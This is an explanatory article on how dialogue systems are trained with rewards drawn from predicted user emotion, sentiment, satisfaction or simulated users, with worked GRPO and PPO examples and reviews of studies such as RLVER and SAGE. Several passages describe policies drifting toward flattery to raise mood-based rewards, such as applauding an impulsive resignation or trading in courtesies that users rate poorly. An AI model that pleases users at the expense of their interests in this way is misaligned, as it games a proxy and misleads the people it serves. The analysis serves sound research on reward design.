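# Learned user models as reward signals in dialogue systems

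## How a prediction about the user becomes a training reward

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers shape how the model converses partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for each attempt and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. For mathematics or code, the reward can come from checking whether the answer is right, but a reply to someone who is upset can't be checked this way. Developers can instead predict something about the user, such as how they feel after the reply, what they need or how they judge their situation, and base the reward on that prediction. Most systems that work this way date from 2025 and 2026, and most are trained on simulated users.

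By 2018, researchers were already treating conversation as a series of scored decisions. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) listed what each kind of system observes, what it can do and what it is rewarded for. A booking agent is rewarded for finishing the task in few turns, while a social chatbot is rewarded for engagement, measured by how many turns a session lasts. XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had attracted more than 660 million users since 2014, aimed for a high expected number of turns per session over the long run. That reward was based on what real people did. But Gao and colleagues also warned that training through interaction with real users can be expensive, which partly explains why later developers turned to predictions and simulations.

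### The training loop

The *policy* is the agent under training, seen as a rule: for any conversation so far, it gives each possible reply a probability. The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise. A *rollout* is one complete practice conversation. A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. A scenario supplies the background and, usually, the user's opening message.
2. The policy draws a reply from its probabilities, the user (real or simulated) answers, and the exchange goes on until the user stops or the conversation reaches a turn limit.
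3. A scoring procedure attaches a reward to the rollout, or to each reply in it.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that replies with better-than-usual rewards become more probable and the rest less probable.

The next round starts from the slightly altered policy.

The best-known method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), leaves out most of step 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an episode in which the model receives a prompt from a dataset, writes one completion, and gets a score, which ends the episode. The completion has no effect on the next prompt. Because a reply in a conversation affects what the user says next, training on whole conversations requires a person or a program to respond to the model.

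Developers often add a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that a learned reward is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. Developers can drop the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answer, but the concern still applies when the reward comes from a learned model of the user.

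### A user who wants to resign tonight

The running example and its numbers are invented. A user has just learned that her employer refused her a promotion, and she tells the agent she wants to send an angry resignation email tonight. A user model estimates her emotion score, which represents how good or bad she feels, at 40 out of 100. The policy produces two candidate replies. Reply A applauds the plan, and the user model predicts that it would raise her score to 70. Reply B acknowledges her anger and mentions the bonus due next month, with a predicted score of 55.

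How hard training pushes on each reply depends on the algorithm. Two of them recur throughout this literature.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced **proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the policy on them. The update relies on an *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than expected, and the expectation comes from a second learned model, the value function. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) explains that rewards come from the environment, while value is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it can expect from here on. If the value function predicted 60 for the resignation conversation, reply A would have an advantage of about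 +10 and reply B about −5. PPO also limits each update by comparing an action's new probability with its old one. With a typical setting of 0.2, it stops crediting any gain once the ratio passes 1.2 or, for an action with a negative advantage, falls below 0.8. Raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 therefore brings no further gain beyond 0.12 in that round. On seven robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

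**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, objects that the value function is typically another model about as large as the policy, with the memory bill to match. GRPO samples several outputs for the same question instead and lets their average serve as the expectation. The advantage of output *i* is

advantage*ᵢ* = (reward*ᵢ* − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

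and every token in that output receives the same advantage. PPO's limit on the probability ratio stays in place. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per mathematics question. In dialogue, "the same question" can mean the same opening scenario, in which case GRPO compares whole conversations, or the same moment within one conversation, in which case it compares single replies. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, take the second route with four replies at a time.

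In the resignation example, if the reward is the user's predicted mood score after the reply, A gets 70 and B gets 55. The mean is 62.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. (Software that divides by *n* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives +0.71 and −0.71.) Training therefore makes applauding the resignation more likely and mentioning the bonus less likely, though the calculation doesn't include whether applause is good for the user. Reply B raised her predicted mood by 15 points, but training still makes it less likely because GRPO compares each reply only with the others in its group.

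A reply's advantage also depends on the other replies in its group. If we add reply C, which calls the plan childish (predicted score 20), and reply D, which recites generic career tips (35), the mean falls to 45, the standard deviation is about 19, and the advantages are roughly +1.31 for A, +0.53 for B, −1.31 for C and −0.53 for D. Training now favours reply B, though less than A. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proved that this dependence on the rest of the group sets GRPO apart from methods that learn from fixed pairs, and that no rewriting of the formula removes it. Groups of two can be practical as well as illustrative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result that two outputs per prompt match or beat sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks, though those benchmarks are not conversations.

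With two replies, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 whenever their scores differ, regardless of the size of the gap. If reply B had scored 69 to A's 70, that one-point gap in predicted mood would affect training as much as the original fifteen-point gap, even though a user model could easily be wrong by one point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The advantages would then be +7.5 and −7.5 for the original pair and +0.5 and −0.5 for the near-tie. Reply A would still be preferred, but a small and possibly spurious difference would have less effect than a large one.

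### Four things that are easy to confuse

The scores of 70 and 55 came from a user model. Other components can also supply a reward, and their names vary from paper to paper.

In RLHF, a **reward model** learns from raters who see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The model learns to give the chosen reply the higher score. The standard formula makes the probability that raters prefer A over B equal to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that raters prefer A. As Lambert notes, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both leaves the predictions unchanged. The score has no zero and no unit, and it reflects the preferences of people who compare replies. A rater who reads the resignation exchange casually might well pick reply B.

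A **user model** predicts a user's state or reaction, such as their emotion, satisfaction, needs or next message. The prediction is at least meant to describe the user, and in principle someone could check it by asking them.

A **user simulator** writes the user's side of the conversation. Developers can prompt a general language model to play the user, or they can train a model for the role. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains "user language models" that take a stated intent and produce the messages a user with that intent would send. A simulator doesn't have to output a score. Simulators also have their own kinds of failure. *MirrorBench* (2026), which tests how human-like they are, lists wordiness, drifting out of the role and losing track of the user's intent.

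A **judge model** scores from outside without playing anyone. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common form for empathetic dialogue: a rubric breaks good support down into written criteria, a language model assesses the reply against them, and the assessments become the reward. A judge might give reply B high marks for honesty while the user model reports that the user would rather have had reply A. (Lambert files judge models under "generative reward modeling", which shows how loose the vocabulary is.)

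One language model can fill several of these roles. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes the user's messages and updates the emotion score that becomes the reward. After every reply, the simulator in *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) returns the user's next message, an update to the user's state, and a decision on whether to stop. Zhu, Huang and colleagues count the absence of a separate judge as an advantage because the training signal then requires no extra model calls. The practice environment in *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does have a judge, but the same underlying model (first Gemini 2.5 Pro, later the cheaper Qwen3-235B) plays the user, judges the replies and acts as director.

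Other systems separate simulating the user from scoring the reply. In *EmoLLM* (2026), a simulator writes the next user message and an evaluator computes the scores for the turn. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) goes further by giving its Supporter (the policy), Seeker (the simulator) and Rewarder (the judge) separate private instructions. The Rewarder also scores each reply before the Seeker answers it, so the score cannot depend on the simulated user's reaction.

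If the same model plays the user and scores her mood, her replies in the transcript can't independently confirm the score. Suppose the model plays an angry user who is resigning, and it wrongly assumes that angry people want applause. When the assistant applauds her, she will write back delighted and her score will go up, both because of the same mistake.

### Three questions to ask of any system

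These systems most commonly predict the user's emotion, often as a single number. Zhu and colleagues track two numbers, one for how upset the user is and one for how willing the user is to engage with or trust the agent, because they consider relief and a better relationship to be different things. Other systems predict which kind of support the user needs, or the user's appraisal, meaning how the user weighs an event against their goals and their ability to cope.

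The user may be real or simulated. A prediction based on a real person's messages can be right or wrong about that person. A simulated user has no feelings apart from its emotion score, so the score can only be wrong about how people in general would react. Unlike a person, a simulator can be reset. Bo and colleagues return theirs to a stored mental state, try another reply from exactly the same point, and continue the conversation for up to three turns to see what follows.

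The score can measure either a level, which is where the user ends up (such as 70), or a change, which is how far the user has moved (such as +30).

| Source | What the reward tracks | User | Level or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, on XiaoIce | Turns per session | Real | Level |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotion score | Simulated | Level at the end |
| Zhu and colleagues | Negative emotion and relationship | Simulated | Change from the start, plus change at each turn |
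| Bo and colleagues | Emotional and cognitive state | Simulated | Change over the next one to three turns |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distance from having empathy needs met | Simulated | Change at each turn |

For the resignation pair, the third question doesn't change the advantages. The changes are 30 and 15, with a mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Both replies started from 40, and subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't affect the advantages. Bo and colleagues observe that, over whole conversations too, maximizing the improvement is equivalent to maximizing the final score, because the user's profile and scenario fix the starting point.

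Rewarding the level of the user's predicted score and rewarding its change can give different results when training compares replies made in different circumstances. Two rollouts with the same opening usually diverge after the first reply, so by the fifth turn one simulated user may be calm and the other furious. If a careless reply lowers the calm user's score from 80 to 75 and a good reply raises the furious user's score from 20 to 45, rewarding the level favors the careless reply, 75 to 45, while rewarding the change favors the good one, +25 to −5. Zhang and colleagues chose change because the level mostly reflects earlier turns, so it can over-reward a poor reply to a contented user and under-reward a strong reply to a miserable one.

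Raw change is hard to compare across scenarios, because thirty points may be easy to gain in one and out of reach in another. Zhu and colleagues therefore fix three reference points per scenario, scoring the starting state 0, a realistic good outcome +1 and a clear breakdown −1. If a good outcome for the resigned user meant an emotion score of 80, reply A would earn 0.75 and reply B 0.375. Where the agent has to refuse a demand, they set the good outcome lower, so that the user only has to end up less frustrated and still willing to talk, not happy with the refusal. In *EIBench*, a language model proposes the reference points and a second model checks them.

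## Sentiment and satisfaction predicted from real users' replies

Except for XiaoIce, the systems compared so far take their scores from simulated users. In an older line of work, developers ask real users to rate a conversation, or infer their reactions from what they type next, and then fit a model that predicts the rating or reaction without asking again.

### Satisfaction as a weighted sum

In the 1990s, telephone agents that gave out train times posed an awkward comparison. An agent that confirmed every detail completed more calls successfully, but its calls ran about twice as long. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, a framework they published in 1997, let users' satisfaction decide how much each of these matters:

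performance = α · N(κ) − (w₁ · N(c₁) + w₂ · N(c₂) + …)

Here κ is task success, measured by how often the cities and times exchanged in the call matched the caller's assigned scenario, corrected for matches expected by chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. N converts each measure into standard deviations from its average, so that the weights are comparable. For example, if calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances becomes −0.83. Developers find the weights α and w by surveying users after their calls and running a multiple linear regression, which picks the weighted sum that best predicts the survey ratings.

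In an example with 16 invented users, Walker and colleagues fitted a regression that modelled satisfaction as 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs) and accounted for 92% of the variance. The number of utterances dropped out of the regression because it correlated closely with repairs. The cautious agent got more details right but scored lower than the other agent (−0.44 against 0.44) because its users spent so much of each call on repairs. On data from TOOT, a real system, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* found that speech recognition accuracy contributed most to satisfaction, followed by task success (weight 0.33) and elapsed time (−0.14).

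Once developers have the weights, they can compute predicted satisfaction from the logs without collecting more ratings, so the formula can be used as a reward. But Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula to other agents or tasks, and later tests support the warning. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the fitted models predicted ratings much better on TOOT's data than on data from another system, ANNIE, and that the framework couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

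### Interaction quality as a reward

A survey at the end of a call yields one number for the whole conversation. For the LEGO corpus, annotators instead rated the interaction quality at each system turn, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), in 400 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line in Pittsburgh. The callers themselves might have given different ratings.

Stefan Ultes trained an estimator on this corpus using features that the speech system logs, such as the recognizer's confidence and the number of rejected inputs, and used its predictions as a reward for agents that find restaurants and hotels. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, replaced those features with the words of the conversation, because chatbots have no speech recognizer to log. The lower level of her network processes the words of each turn in both directions and gives more weight to the informative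 ones. The upper level processes the turns in order and outputs a probability for each of the five ratings. Averaged over the five ratings, the network recovered 55% of the annotators' labels, compared with 54% for Ultes's network and 20% for guessing. Its rank correlation with the annotators was 0.83, so it often missed the exact rating but usually got the order right.

The standard reward for booking agents subtracts one point per turn and adds 20 if the user got the right information. Rojas-Barahona kept the turn penalty and replaced the bonus with predicted quality:

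reward = −(number of turns) + 5 × (predicted quality − 1)

A nine-turn dialogue therefore receives a reward of 11 if the predicted quality is 5, and 1 if it is 3. The reward no longer includes a check on whether the user got the right bus.

On a version of the bus task with four constraints, agents trained on either reward succeeded in 99% of dialogues. With six constraints, the quality reward led to 97% success and the standard one to 81%, even though the quality reward ignored success. It also shortened dialogues from 11 turns to 8.9. These figures are averages over three training runs, and both training and testing used simulated users whose sentences came from templates, whereas the estimator had learned from real callers. When Rojas-Barahona moved the estimator to a restaurant task in a preliminary test, success fell to 44%, against 99% for the standard reward. She notes that Ultes's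 features transfer better because a rejected input means much the same thing in any domain.

### Sentiment and laughter in the next message

Open-ended chat has no set task to complete, such as finding a bus, so Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, looked for signs of enjoyment in users' replies. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of user input and bot response, of which 45,179 remained after they filtered out profanity and invalid input. Users could also vote individual responses up or down.

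The team computed about 30 candidate rewards and kept those that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. Conversation length failed this test, although XiaoIce's developers had built their reward on it. Two of the surviving rewards depend only on the user's next message:

- **User sentiment.** DeepMoji, a network that learned from Twitter to predict which emojis go with a text, gives a probability for each of 64 common emojis. The researchers assigned every emoji a weight, higher for happier ones, and took the weighted sum.
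- **User laughter.** A program counts strings such as "ha" and "lol".

In the combined reward, the user's sentiment and laughter each had a weight of 0.10, so only a fifth of the reward came purely from how the person reacted. Two measures of similarity between the user's message and the bot's had weights of 0.15 each. The rest scored the bot's own text: 0.10 for asking questions, 0.10 for positive sentiment, and 0.15 for each of two measures of avoiding repetition. The researchers set the weights by hand after trying three sets.

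Training was offline, using only stored conversations. This lets developers test a policy before anyone talks to it, which matters because people sometimes teach live chatbots to be offensive. The drawback is that training provides no evidence of how users would respond to a new reply. If the value estimate for an unfamiliar reply happens to be too high, no user response corrects it, and training pushes the policy towards that reply. One bot trained this way, with a reward for asking questions, produced little except garbled questions.

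Jaques and colleagues' first remedy was to run the value network five times with random parts switched off and take the lowest estimate, so that replies with uncertain estimates scored lower. Their second was to add a Kullback–Leibler penalty, as in RLHF.

Eighty crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

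| Model | Sum of the five ratings (out of 35) | Reward from users' messages (z-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without the remedies | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the penalty | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning (a softer variant) with the penalty | 11.30 | 0.25 |

New users wrote happier messages to the two penalized bots than to the starting model, which was the goal of the training, but they rated the bots clearly lower. The largest drop was in diversity, and the trained bots did repeat themselves more in the transcripts. A second experiment with a better starting model had the same outcome (18.59 before training, 14.67 for the best trained bot).

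These results don't establish that sentiment is a bad target, because Jaques and colleagues also trained eight bots on one reward each, and all eight totalled less than 16.03, including one trained on users' own votes (14.53). Training on a small, fixed set of conversations probably hurt every bot, whatever its reward. The votes were also sparse, since users rarely clicked. Jaques and colleagues argue that implicit signals work better than votes because the sentiment-trained bot scored 2.60 on quality and the vote-trained bot 2.53, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. The bot with the best total of the eight (15.48) was rewarded for not repeating itself, which requires no prediction about the user.

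Training on laughter had an odd side effect. The bots didn't become funny. They became, by the researchers' description, extremely supportive and cheerful.

### Ratings from the people in the conversation

A more direct approach is to train a model on what participants themselves report. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used 672 conversations in which people brought their own problems and tasks to an AI assistant. Participants reported how much empathy they wanted before each conversation and how much they had perceived afterwards. Perceived empathy correlated with their satisfaction at 0.64.

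The reward model is a frozen language model with a small trainable network on top. It maps the whole conversation to a number from 0 to 1, and training minimizes the squared difference between that number and the participant's rating. Its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the real ratings, accounting for a little under a fifth of the variation between conversations, and the average error was 0.13. That could be accurate enough to compare two chatbots over hundreds of conversations, but the model would often misrank the few replies to one user in a GRPO group.

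The researchers also built versions of the reward model for particular kinds of task, trained on more than the participants' ratings. Two members of the team described good empathy for each group of tasks. A language model then rewrote conversations to fit or violate those descriptions, and the researchers trained each reward model to score the fitting version above the original and the original above the violating one. A high score from these models therefore partly reflects the researchers' view of empathy.

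Shayegani and colleagues used the models to score agents and left reinforcement learning for future work. They report that fine-tuning on the rewritten conversations closed 73% of the gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they got. However, they used their reward model to estimate empathy after fine-tuning, so that model's errors affect the result. People in distress also wanted much more empathy than people learning a skill, so maximizing a reward that always rises with perceived empathy would give the second group more than they wanted.

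### Learning from follow-up messages

Asking people for ratings is slow and chat logs are plentiful, so much of the work since 2025 extracts feedback from what users write after a reply, such as "that's wrong" or "shorter, please". These messages are more judgments of the reply than reports of a feeling, but they play the same role in training.

Estimates of how often users give feedback differ widely, even within WildChat, a public set of conversations between people and GPT models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 of its conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user turns. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups and found 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. The first paper counts a request for missing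 information as negative feedback. The second, when building its training data, treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and so as positive. A question such as "Could you say more about the side effects?" could therefore get opposite labels in the two papers.

Missed feedback may also explain some of it. Two human annotators agreed substantially on whether a turn contained feedback (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70). But when Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

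Praise is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on who is using the system and why. In logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people go to test models, the prompts that led to positive feedback were of lower quality than random ones. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, the prompts that led to positive feedback had the highest average quality.

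#### Turning the messages into a reward

Peng and colleagues discarded the neutral messages and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples, each labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The model estimates the probabilities that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the reward is one plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. Unlike the RLHF reward model described earlier, this one has a fixed scale, so its scores are comparable across prompts.

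The researchers used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 33.1 to 41.3, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. However, AlpacaEval's scores come from a judge model, not from the kind of people who wrote the feedback.

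A few wrong labels can strongly affect these models. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. In test cases where refusing was right, the smaller of their two reward models scored the refusal higher 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. But the corrections lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was right, from 97% to 72%, a drop that gets less attention in the paper.

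*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does without a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the policy the user's follow-up and measure how much less or more likely each token of its earlier reply becomes. The advantage of a token is

log (probability given the follow-up ÷ original probability)

If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, "Hey" becomes less likely once that request is taken into account. If its probability fell from 0.20 to 0.05 (invented numbers), its advantage would be about −1.4, while the rest of the email might be barely affected. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7 and got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions,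 so the signal is still present in unfiltered logs, but weak.

#### Whether the content of feedback helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps a model improve. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from scratch. A reward model preferred the complaint-based version in only 48% of cases when the complaint was included in its input, and in 19% when it wasn't. Training smaller models on the complaint-based rewrites raised their scores on a set of short questions, but on longer, harder questions they scored lower than models trained on the rewrites from scratch.

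Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that model judges miss some of the benefit of user feedback. They planted known errors in good answers and had models revise the answers with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. In cases where the large model fixed the error only with feedback, a strong judge model preferred the corrected revision to the uncorrected one 55% of the time. Judges tended to miss the errors that models couldn't find on their own and to favor changes of style.

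This is good evidence that the first team's comparison understated the value of feedback. It doesn't settle whether training on feedback works, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers without training a model, and a language model wrote the feedback in the planted-error test. With real complaints, fix rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. Those figures are less reliable because the model that judged whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa of 0.24).

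They also found that only 48% of real complaints should change the answer for everyone. The rest reflected personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A reward model trained on pooled replies from all users would learn from that complaint that the original recipe was bad.

### Messages that mislead

All of these methods infer something about a person from a few words, and some ordinary messages break the inference.

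In a transcript from Jaques and colleagues, the bot wishes the user a great day, and the user answers "oh thank you that's very sweet of you". A sentiment model would score this as a success, although the bot has only offered a courtesy and the user is returning it. A policy can earn this reward from almost anyone by being nice, which may partly explain why users wrote happier messages to bots they rated lower.

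Sarcastic replies can be misread as positive. "Great, thanks a lot" after a wrong answer contains two positive words, and counting "lol" can't distinguish laughing with the bot from laughing at it. Jaques and colleagues chose DeepMoji partly because it had done well on sarcasm benchmarks, but they applied it only to the user's message, and the evidence of sarcasm is often in the bot's preceding reply. A language model that processes the whole exchange has a better chance of detecting it. Peng and colleagues also had theirs default to "neutral" when it lacked strong evidence, so some replies it would have misread are discarded instead.

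A user may stop replying because she got what she needed or because she gave up. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of their roughly 20,000 conversations because those ended after a single reply. Methods that need a next message learn only from people who kept talking. Complaints outnumber praise by 17 to 1 in the WildChat sample, and one plausible reason is that satisfied people have less reason to write again. A change of subject is nearly as uninformative as silence. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes a reward from keywords in the next message and reduces it when the message has little in common with what came before.

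A sentiment reward can penalize a good reply when the user is angry about something other than the agent. Suppose a woman tells the agent she wants to resign tonight, and it asks, "What happened?" She writes three furious sentences about her manager, so the question gets a low score, although she may be glad that someone asked. If the agent had wished her a lovely evening, she might have typed "thanks, you too", and that message would have scored high. Over many conversations, training on this reward would steer the policy away from painful subjects. Rewarding the change in sentiment instead of the level wouldn't fix this, because people often get angrier as they explain.

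It helps to have people rate something other than the user's mood. The LEGO annotators rated the interaction, and Shayegani and colleagues' participants rated the assistant's empathy. The hindsight method partly addresses the problem with less effort, because the policy itself determines whether the user's message is relevant to its reply. When Kleine Buening and colleagues followed an email draft with the question "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. A furious account of a bad manager is a harder test, because it responds directly to the agent's question but isn't a complaint about the agent.

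## Simulated users that report an emotion score

A language model that plays a simulated user can also report an emotion score after every reply, so developers don't have to infer the user's feelings from occasional messages. But the score describes a character that a language model invented, so how developers design that character matters a good deal.

Most of this section covers work based on SAGE, a design first used to test models. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used it to rank 18 language models by the emotion scores that simulated users reported after talking to them. Two months later, largely the same team at Tencent turned it into the training environment for RLVER.

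### How SAGE builds a user

Each user consists of four pieces of text and a starting emotion score between 0 and 100.

- **Persona.** A language model receives random seeds: a few character traits such as "anger" or "suspicion", three sentences the person might say to a friend, and an age. From these it makes up a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking.
- **Background.** The model then writes the event that the user wants to talk about, including the timeline, the people in conflict and the solutions that have already failed.
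- **Goal.** This is what the user openly wants. In the emotional-support scenarios it is always a heart-to-heart talk.
- **Hidden intention.** This is what the user wants to get out of the talk but may not say outright.

The user's hidden intention largely determines the score. When the model writes the user's background, it also has to specify which kinds of reply fit that intention and raise the user's emotion, and which miss it and lower the emotion. Much of the scoring rule therefore exists before the agent's first reply.

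In RLVER's 500 training scenarios, each simulated user has one of eight hidden intentions. In half of the scenarios, the user wants deep empathy, an attentive listener, sincere praise, or to hear that they aren't at fault. In the other half, the user wants help with self-reflection, a critical analysis of what went wrong, an explanation of other people's behavior, or advice that works.

### One turn of the conversation

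After each reply from the agent, SAGE calls the language model twice:

(new score, thoughts) = f_emo(user, conversation so far, old score)

message = f_reply(user, conversation so far, new score, thoughts)

In the first call, the model writes answers to a fixed series of questions about what the agent is trying to express, whether that fits the user's goal and hidden intention, what the user is thinking, and how the user feels about the reply. The model then gives a change between −10 and +10, which is added to the old score.

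In the second call, the model uses the thoughts from the first call and a description of the new emotional state to write the user's next message. At a score of 100, the user thanks the agent and says goodbye. Between 40 and 70, the user has no strong feelings, and between 10 and 40, the user responds rather negatively. If the score gets very low, the user leaves the conversation. The message may hint at the hidden intention but not reveal it.

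Suppose the woman who wants to resign tonight is a SAGE user (the numbers are again invented). If her hidden intention is to hear that she isn't at fault, applauding the resignation might raise her emotion score by 8 points and mentioning the bonus might raise it by 2. If she wants someone to analyze the situation critically, applauding might lower the score by 4 and mentioning the bonus might raise it by 7. Her opening message could be the same in both cases, so the agent has to work out what she wants from hints in her later messages.

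Each reply can move the score by at most 10 points. A user who starts at 40 therefore needs at least six replies to reach 100, and four very bad replies bring the score to zero.

The prompt defines emotion as a mixture of mood and participation, meaning whether the user enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user's life is going well. The woman could reach 100 even if she was still refused the promotion and had sent her resignation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared the score with other measures, including human annotators' predictions.

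### From test to training reward

Wang and colleagues used these users to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The reward is the user's final emotion score divided by 100:

reward = e_T ÷ 100

A conversation that ends with an emotion score of 85 earns a reward of 0.85, regardless of what happened earlier. It ends when the simulated user leaves or after a maximum of ten turns, although the paper's list of settings gives eight. The paper is also inconsistent about rewards during the conversation. The method section mentions using the current emotion score at each turn, but in the description of the experiments, the final score is the reward for the entire dialogue.

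Zhu and colleagues object that standard GRPO gives every turn in a conversation equal credit. With a single final reward, a tactless opening followed by a good recovery earns the same as two good replies.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 new scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. ("Verifiable" in RLVER's full name, reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, means that the simulator gives its reasons, not that anyone can check the score against a fact.)

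| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

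The benchmark score is the average final emotion score. A conversation counts as a success if the user reaches 100 and a failure if the user ends below 10. The best model improved from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4) and GPT-4o (79.9). Its other abilities changed little, with mathematics falling by 1.2 points, instruction following falling by 1.8, and coding rising by 1.3. PPO without thinking gained 6.6 points on coding, which is unlikely to come from training on emotional support, so differences of a few points on these tests probably don't mean much.

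Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to label the support strategies in each reply, then averaged the change in the user's emotion score after each strategy. Early in training, nearly every strategy lowered the score, and advice lowered it by about 4 points on average. After training with PPO and thinking, the model still rarely gave advice, but its advice now raised the score, so it had apparently learned when to offer it. The model also used much more empathy and praise.

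### How much depends on DeepSeek-V3

In SAGE's original ranking, DeepSeek-V3 scored only 37.6 as the supporter when it also played the user. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scores more than twice that with users played by DeepSeek-V3. So training went beyond copying DeepSeek-V3's own way of comforting people and produced replies that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly but doesn't usually write.

Because DeepSeek-V3 scores the conversations in both training and testing, the 79.2 partly reflects how that particular model scores. New scenarios test whether the policy can handle new stories, but they can't reveal any quirks in the shared scoring. Even with the same simulator, the gains were smaller when the subject changed. On a set of casual conversations, the best model rose from 37.8 to 62.1 and still failed in 30% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3.

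A later replication offers some evidence from other simulators. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated RLVER-style training on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, using GRPO. The model's SAGE score rose from 53.87 to an average of 72.01 over three training runs. On EIBench, with Qwen3-Max in place of DeepSeek-V3, its score rose from −22.40 to −9.79.

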